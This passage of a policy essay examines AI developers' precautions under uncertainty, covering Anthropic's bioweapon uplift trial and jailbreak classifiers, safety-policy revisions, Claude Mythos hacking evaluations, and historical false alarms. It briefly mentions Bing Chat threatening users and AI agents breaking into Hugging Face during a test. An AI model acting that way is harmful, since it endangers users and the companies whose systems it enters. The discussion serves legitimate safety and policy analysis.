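The most direct evidence came from a small trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten contractors who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, the internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. With Sonnet 4, the score was 1.70 times the internet group's. Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times.

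Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was under the limit of 2.8, so a company that required proof of danger could have released it on the old terms. Anthropic thought the ratio was too close to the limit to rule the danger out. That seems right for such a small trial, in which each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the internet group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, over the limit. The trial also tested only whether people could write a plan, and carrying one out is much harder.

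Opus 4 also did better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't certain the model posed a severe risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion. The results are weak evidence that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, but quite good evidence that nobody could rule this out, which was all the policy required.

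### What the safeguards covered and cost

The main safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate language models that check users' questions and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and acceptable requests, and at first aimed them only at biological weapons. It designed them to stop *universal jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections. Experts had told the company that someone making a weapon would need help over a long period and many exchanges, so it did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Vetted organisations could get exemptions.

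Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. It added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief with a copy of them could run the model without the classifiers. Two people had to approve any access to the weights, and the company began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes files as large as the weights slow to copy out.

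Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" and expected the classifiers to block legitimate questions only in a narrow range of traffic. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security and related jobs. When it announced the next major version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had managed all this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no sums of money with these descriptions, so the public has to take its word that the safeguards were cheap. That is believable because the safeguards were narrow in scope and most customers never ask about viruses.

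Anthropic announced the safeguards without giving a date or test score for deciding whether to remove them. Nine months later the company still couldn't settle the question for its models, and its new policy promised to maintain or improve the protections. The provisional safeguards had in effect become standing ones. This can happen whenever doubt is enough to trigger a restriction, because the restriction stays in place until the doubt is resolved.

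### Promises loosened at the same time

About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The version of 14 May excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which the company defined to include any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights, whatever their technical skill. Critics objected that a company shouldn't weaken a standard just before it has to meet it, and that nobody outside knew how many employees the change covered. Anthropic said the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

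Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also criticized Anthropic for dropping, in March 2025, a 2023 promise to define the fourth level of its safeguards by the time a model reached the third. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the board has to approve any changes. The company later added that it had defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete replied that Anthropic had also promised detailed tests to give early warning of those capabilities, which were still missing.

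Anthropic listed both changes in its public changelog, so "quietly" is a little unfair. The rest of the criticism is stronger. The explanation about insiders makes sense for biological weapons, but the timing invited suspicion, and only Anthropic judged whether it had kept its promises. The company kept the classifiers but loosened two requirements that would probably have been harder to meet: protecting the weights from its own staff and preparing for much more capable models.

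### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar decisions in mid-2025. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. It acknowledged in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. In August Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra precautions because the model had reached an alert threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons. The company sets these thresholds below the level of capability that worries it, so that it has time to respond.

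The three companies asked their staff to show different things. Anthropic's staff had to show that safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI's framework required safeguards once a model had reached High capability, and the company acted as if its model had reached that level without having established that it had. This left more to the company's discretion, because a less cautious team could have responded to the same uncertainty by waiting to apply safeguards. Google DeepMind relied on an early trigger, which avoids some of the argument over what to do when in doubt but works only if the tests behind the trigger are sound.

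All three companies made much the same decision, so the wording of the rules may have mattered less than each company's ability to afford the safeguards and still sell the model.

### The February 2026 revision

By February 2026 Anthropic had lost much of its confidence in capability thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

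Anthropic responded by rewriting its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company had committed in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The classifiers are in the first group. The strongest protections against hostile governments are in the second, and the company cited a study by the research organisation RAND that described the highest level of such security as "currently not possible".

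Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a *highly capable* model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet reduced its own risks as far. Both seem unlikely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the second situation requires every competitor with such a model to meet that standard at the same time.

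Anthropic's main argument for the change was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. In the worked example, withholding the model required evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.45. If rivals' models would cause 80% of the harm anyway, withholding this one prevents only 200 units of harm instead of 1,000. The required ratio then rises to 12.25, so a flag from the better test, which has a ratio of 8, would no longer justify withholding the model.

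But rivals would also supply most of the benefits. If they replaced 80% of the benefits as well, the public would lose only 10 units from an unnecessary restriction instead of 50, and the required ratio would fall back to 2.45. Rivals can't replace the company's own revenue, but that matters much more to the company than to the public. They also may not replace its safety research or its influence on the industry, and Anthropic argues that a responsible developer would lose its ability to do that research if it held back. The public case for going ahead therefore depends largely on the value of those contributions, which the company itself is badly placed to judge.

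### Karnofsky's reasons and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own, has also defended the rewrite on other grounds. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build the required security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He thinks a company that paused while the evidence was still ambiguous would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some rivals would see the pause as an opportunity.

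He also worried about how the old promise affected the company's judgement. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have severely damaged the business, and he thought it would have done the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that models *lacked* dangerous capabilities, although he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. He thinks the classifiers were such a goal and that the policy got many departments to cooperate on them, though he isn't sure they were worth all the effort.

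Critics worry that the first company to abandon a promise to pause invites others to do the same, and that regulators will dismiss safety recommendations from a company that doesn't follow them itself. The dispute continued in November, when a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

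Karnofsky's point about pressure is his best, because people are less likely to make an honest finding if they will be punished for it. The critics are right that the promise would have mattered most when keeping it was painful, and that Anthropic withdrew it before then. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading company would have kept such a promise. If he is right, the public lost little protection when Anthropic withdrew it, but nobody should rely on voluntary promises for the most expensive precautions. He largely accepts this and agrees that safety can't be left to the companies.

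One early result supports the preference for achievable goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme, and finished in October, almost three months early. But the company had chosen this goal partly because it thought it could achieve it.

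### A threshold met in advance

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, revised in July, was still in force when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company now puts less weight on ruling dangerous capabilities in or out and more on assessing the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes this approach. It bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, some of which the company calls only "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". This is more candid than a pass or a fail, but it gives outsiders no clear point at which the company would have to act differently.

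The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic rewrote it in April and again in July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model can meet the threshold by replacing the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes *or expects* AI progress at double the normal rate, and research automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

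*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

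In one way this rule is more cautious than the one for Opus 4, since the company counted a danger as present before it had seen it in any model. But the finding has milder consequences. Under the current policy, it can lead to an outside review of the company's risk assessment, and it calls for better security and monitoring, but it requires a delay only in the two unlikely situations described earlier. Crossing one of the policy's most serious thresholds therefore did not automatically stop anything. Karnofsky had predicted that staff would assess risk more honestly if the consequences were less severe, and the November filing is some evidence for that.

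### Six weeks

From May 2025 until late 2026, developers whose tests could not settle the question readily adopted precautions that were narrow, inexpensive and easy to reverse, but avoided committing themselves to expensive ones. Anthropic did restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, but by then it had fairly direct evidence of the model's hacking ability. It is difficult to tell from outside whether a company behaving this way has carefully weighed the consequences of error or cares mainly about revenue, because it bears most of the cost of its own restraint and only a little of the harm from a missed danger.

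On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that, as a precaution, it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to make its weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment (Amodei, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to navigate a dangerous period safely, though he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, according to Nolan. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the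 general release of new advanced models.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If he is right, a company has now accepted a significant loss without proof that its next model would be dangerous. No rule seems to have required this. Anthropic's July policy says only that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover, so it remained free to decide otherwise.

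Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic's own trial of such a delay lasts 14 days. The delay may also have cost the company less than he suggests, since its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although investors may have been reacting to other news. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

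## How early warnings and early precautions have turned out

It is too early to judge Anthropic's six-week delay, but people have had decades to find out whether some older precautions were necessary. Sceptics suspect that false alarms are common, while advocates of precaution think missed dangers are the bigger problem. The historical record should help test both claims, though it is harder to interpret than either side usually admits.

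### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies on neglected warnings in 2001. Its editors had also asked industry for examples of precautions that later proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their chapter in the second volume, published in 2013. They searched the literature for terms like "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called false alarms, most of them from four publications.

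Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if it met two conditions. First, the authorities had acted on their suspicion, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and had not just decided to study the risk further. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% to 95%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four cases met both conditions.

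| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The authorities never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution traded one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were an American decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned, the slow approval of irradiated food, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme.

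The swine flu programme began after twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link between the vaccine and a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

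Ford's decision looks better given what he knew. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had prevented all the economic damage, the programme would have paid for itself at a 3% chance of a pandemic like 1957's or a 6% chance of one like 1968's. If it had prevented only half the damage, those chances would have had to be twice as high. Counting the lives saved would make the required chances much lower. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction.

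Ford may still have had a better option. One member of the committee that advised the government on vaccines suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner conclude that more research could not have prevented any of the four false alarms, but a few months of watching would have been enough to prevent this one. However, waiting might have been disastrous if the virus had returned.

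### What the count can show

Hansen and Tickner's review can't establish how often precautions are unnecessary, because its 88 cases are alleged false alarms, not a sample of precautions. Measuring that rate would require a list of all precautions, or a random selection of them. A list of allegations leaves out successful precautions that nobody complained about and unnecessary ones that nobody wrote about. Finding four false alarms among the 88 cases therefore doesn't mean that under 5% of precautions are false alarms, and it doesn't establish Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. The review does show that people who complain of false alarms often choose poor examples.

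Even that conclusion depends on how the reviewers classified the cases. Leaving aside the three categories that don't concern whether the danger was real, 28 risks were real, 4 were illusory and 32 are undecided. The share of false alarms could be from about 6%, if all the undecided risks are real, to 56%, if they are all illusory. It would be 12.5% if the undecided risks divide in the same proportion as the settled ones. Very few suspected risks can ever meet the reviewers' standard for a false alarm, because evidence of harmlessness is hard to collect. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

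The standard for calling a risk real may have been looser. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the review for treating risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objected, for example, that the reviewers took regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause and effect. Such criteria can hide false alarms by counting them as real risks. The 2013 list still classes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American food regulators consider generally safe, as a real risk.

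Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may be rare partly because regulators try so hard to avoid them, and accept more missed dangers as a result. If a demanding standard of evidence has kept the rate low, a government that lowered the standard, as advocates of precaution want, should expect more false alarms than the record contains.

### A precaution that killed people

The review counts only illusory dangers, so it also leaves out excessive responses to real ones. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi measured the effects of one possible example, Japan's shutdown of its other nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Japan burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less electricity, and more of them died in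 very cold weather.

Neidell and his colleagues estimated that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, where 28% of the population lived. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total was around 4,600. By comparison, the evacuation around Fukushima led to about 1,230 deaths, and one projection put the eventual deaths from radiation at 130.

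The economists could measure the shutdown's effect on electricity users, but not what accidents it prevented. By the rough national estimate, it would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. That seems very unlikely, although preventing a single much worse accident near a large city could have changed the result. Japan could also have kept the most earthquake-prone reactors closed and restarted the others sooner, or protected poor households from the higher prices.

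Hansen and Tickner would probably not call this a false alarm, because a reactor had melted down. They class American fears of nuclear power as a case where critics ignored part of the risk, such as radioactive waste. But someone in an unheated flat suffers the same harm whether the danger behind the policy was illusory or real but smaller than the harm from the precaution. Counting only false alarms therefore understates how often precautions do more harm than they prevent.

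### GPT-2

AI has a much shorter record, and its first well-known case is a language model that now seems very weak. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs on a given topic, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. The company released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It admitted that it was not sure this was the right decision and that other researchers could reproduce the model.

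Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language reacted mostly negatively. Some said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and gave some outside partners early access to the largest. The partners found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but when OpenAI published the full version nine months later, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest, with average scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

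The nine quiet months before GPT-2's full release are weak evidence about the full model, since the public didn't have it, but better evidence about the smaller versions. The period after the full release is more informative, and no major harm from GPT-2 is known to have followed. The delay was probably unnecessary for this model, though the burden was small. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he approved of the gradual release but doubted whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark of OpenAI replied that the field needed examples of how to handle risky research before the stakes became high.

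OpenAI's broader warning in 2019 proved more accurate, as some of the misuses the company feared have since happened, though with much better models. Defense One (2024) describes five influence operations, some of them based in Russia and China, that used OpenAI's tools over three months. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages in more natural English.

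OpenAI was less successful at predicting which misuses would be common. When it gave customers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, it had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it then stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers because it worried about long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on rule violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

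A sceptic can call the alarm over GPT-2 false because the model itself was fairly harmless, while an advocate of precaution can call it early because later models did help propagandists and scammers. Both are right, but the sceptic's point matters more for the 2019 decision, because withholding GPT-2 could do little to stop people misusing a different model years later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

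The argument about hype returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

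In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom others had accused of alarmism, took the criticism seriously and put himself at "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated the model's abilities.

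A developer that withholds a model invites this suspicion, because most people then can't check whether the restriction was necessary. Independent testers with special access can help. The UK's AI Security Institute ran some of the first outside tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could do before April 2025. In a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours, Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps.

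These simulations had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. In later AISI tests, a newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most useful review of the dispute. The research group treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results from an early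 version of Mythos or at benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than from the model's greater ability. A start-up called AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools.

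Schneier was therefore partly right. Nobody had shown that Mythos was much better at finding flaws on a fixed budget, though Epoch AI thought it gave fewer false reports and was better at judging which flaws mattered. His complaint about patches needs some qualification, since Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release had contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic's claim about exploitation held up well. Exploiting flaws is a more worrying skill than finding them, because an attacker who can quickly exploit known flaws leaves defenders less time to patch them.

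None of this shows that the restriction prevented an attack. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had come out without causing a catastrophe, but it was a weaker model, and a few months without a disaster is weak evidence about either model. By the autumn, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test, which at least made it clear that AI systems could break into real companies. The alarm about what Mythos could do was well founded, but how much harm a wider release would have caused is still unknown.

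### When nothing happens

A successful precaution can look the same as an unnecessary one. Before 2000, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide on repairs. Few serious failures occurred at the new year, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or weren't needed to avoid one.

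The more effective a precaution is, the less anyone can learn from the absence of a disaster about whether the danger was real. Suppose a real danger would certainly cause a disaster if nobody acted, and the precaution prevents it 90% of the time. The absence of a disaster then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so someone who began with a 50% chance that the danger was real should lower it only to about 47%. If nobody had taken the precaution, the same outcome would have proved that the danger was not real.

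The best way to tell whether a precaution prevented harm is to look at people who didn't take it. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world in the winter of 1976, including in countries without a mass vaccination programme, so American vaccines can't explain its absence. The comparison is less clear for the Year 2000 computer problem. Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But they benefited from repairs that international software suppliers had already made, and some of their organisations may have depended less on old programs.

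Engineers could confirm that the year 2000 computer problem was real by setting a machine's clock forward and watching the program fail. The worst predictions may have been wrong, but some faults survived the repairs, and one led a laboratory in Sheffield to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. There may be no similar way to confirm the danger from an AI capability that nobody can test yet.

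The record of past warnings is useless for judging warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to see one come true. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this problem about particle colliders. People can still learn from past warnings about disasters that leave survivors, such as most epidemics and cyberattacks.

Both sides also choose their cases after they know the outcome. The European Environment Agency's first volume contained only missed dangers, while Hansen and Tickner drew on lists of alleged false alarms. In AI, a sceptic of precaution will mention GPT-2 and an advocate the hacking agents. A fairer record would include every public warning, written down when it was made, along with what result would prove it wrong. Nobody seems to have compiled one for AI.

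### How many false alarms are too many

Even an accurate rate of false alarms would not settle the dispute, because the rate people should accept depends on how the added cost of missing a danger compares with the cost of a false alarm. In the worked example, a missed danger costs 1,000 units more than a caught one. Dividing 1,000 by the cost of a false alarm gives the number of false alarms a company can accept for each real danger it catches.

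| Precaution | Acceptable false alarms per real danger | As a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (5 units) | 200 | 99.5% |
| Withholding the model (50 units) | 20 | 95% |
| Long halt (500 units) | 2 | 67% |

These limits apply to the weakest alarm the company should act on, so the alarms it acts on should be better than this on average. The limits also assume that the precaution works.

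An advocate who accepts Price's benchmark for extinction could tolerate about 10 million false alarms for each real one, and someone who follows maximin could tolerate any number. But anyone who uses Bostrom's figures for never building superintelligence should require at least 34 real dangers for every false alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2024 essay, wanted policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They can tolerate any number of false alarms that lead to those policies, because such alarms do no net harm, but very few that lead to restrictions on development.

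People can accept many more false alarms when an alarm leads to further investigation rather than a restriction. If each model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 49 of every 50 models studied will be harmless, but the better test is still worth running if it takes few enough resources.

On the least favourable reading, Hansen and Tickner's list contains 36 illusory risks and 28 real ones, or about 1.3 false alarms for each real danger. All three precautions in the table would still be worthwhile at that rate, but there is no reason to expect warnings about AI to have the same record as warnings about food and chemicals. Public false alarms may also make people less willing to believe the next warning. If that loss of trust made wrongly withholding a model twice as harmful, the company could tolerate only 10 false alarms per real danger instead of 20.

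## Whether evidence can arrive in time, and who must produce it

The record of past warnings can't show whether a new AI system is dangerous, so governments need fresh evidence, which may come too late to use. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and what reduces them emerges slowly. A government that acts on weak evidence may entrench a useless or harmful rule, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

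David Collingridge described an older form of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so many people depend on the technology that changing it has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". Businesses are adopting AI quickly, with the share of firms using it in OECD countries rising from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026).

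In the worked example, this kind of dependence makes evidence less valuable. The better test was worth 10.3 units per model when restricting a model cost 50. If customers have come to rely on the model by the time the result arrives, so that restricting it costs 100, the same test is worth only 4.6. Once the cost passes about 140, the test is worth nothing, because the company should leave even a flagged model on sale. These figures exclude any harm the model does before the result arrives.

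Laws usually take longer to develop than tests. Legislators often need years to draft, negotiate and implement a major law, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, so they may miss systems that gain their abilities from extra computing after training.

The pace of AI development may also increase. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A laboratory trial with human volunteers would still take weeks, however fast the models improved.

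### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. They wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted a plan that set out in advance which policies would suit which conditions.

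Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high bar for evidence favours inaction, because the evidence available to governments is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and there are no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. AI companies also employ or fund many of the researchers.

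Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry affiliations that the article didn't list.

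The quotations sound alike, but the similarity shows only that people can use a demand for evidence to stall. Casper and colleagues themselves accept that there are critical uncertainties about AI. The missing affiliations are a good reason to read the article more sceptically, but they don't refute it.

Casper and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of regulation is much more useful. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while *process* regulation limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

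The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard of evidence only to policies that commit a government heavily. He and a somewhat different group have since asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers. Casper and colleagues want much the same information, but would rely more on legal duties and less on incentives. Neither side fully explains what a government should do if the information it gets is still inconclusive.

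After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Bommasani became one of the main writers of their June 2025 report on frontier AI policy. The experts said they were uncertain whether the people who foresee the most extreme risks are right, but that if they are, the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious. Because this argument doesn't estimate how likely the danger is, it could by itself justify only fairly undemanding measures. The experts mostly recommended measures of that kind, including disclosure, independent assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

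### Why companies may not look

AI developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development, and how it performed in internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Outsiders can rarely find it out themselves, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and companies have internal models more capable than any they sell.

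A company may also have little reason to find out more. Suppose the company in the worked example would bear a tenth of the harm from a missed danger and half the loss from a restriction. If the better test flagged its model, the company would expect to lose about 14 units by releasing it anyway and 25 by restricting it. It would release the model whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing to the company, although it is worth 10.3 units to society as a whole. Real companies care about other things too, including their reputations, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties and that legal liability for it is unclear.

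Under liability law, knowing about a danger can even count against a company. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice warning companies that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may be supplying evidence for a future lawsuit. If nobody has to document dangers, a company's safest legal course may be to put as little as possible in writing.

### Rules that make evidence appear

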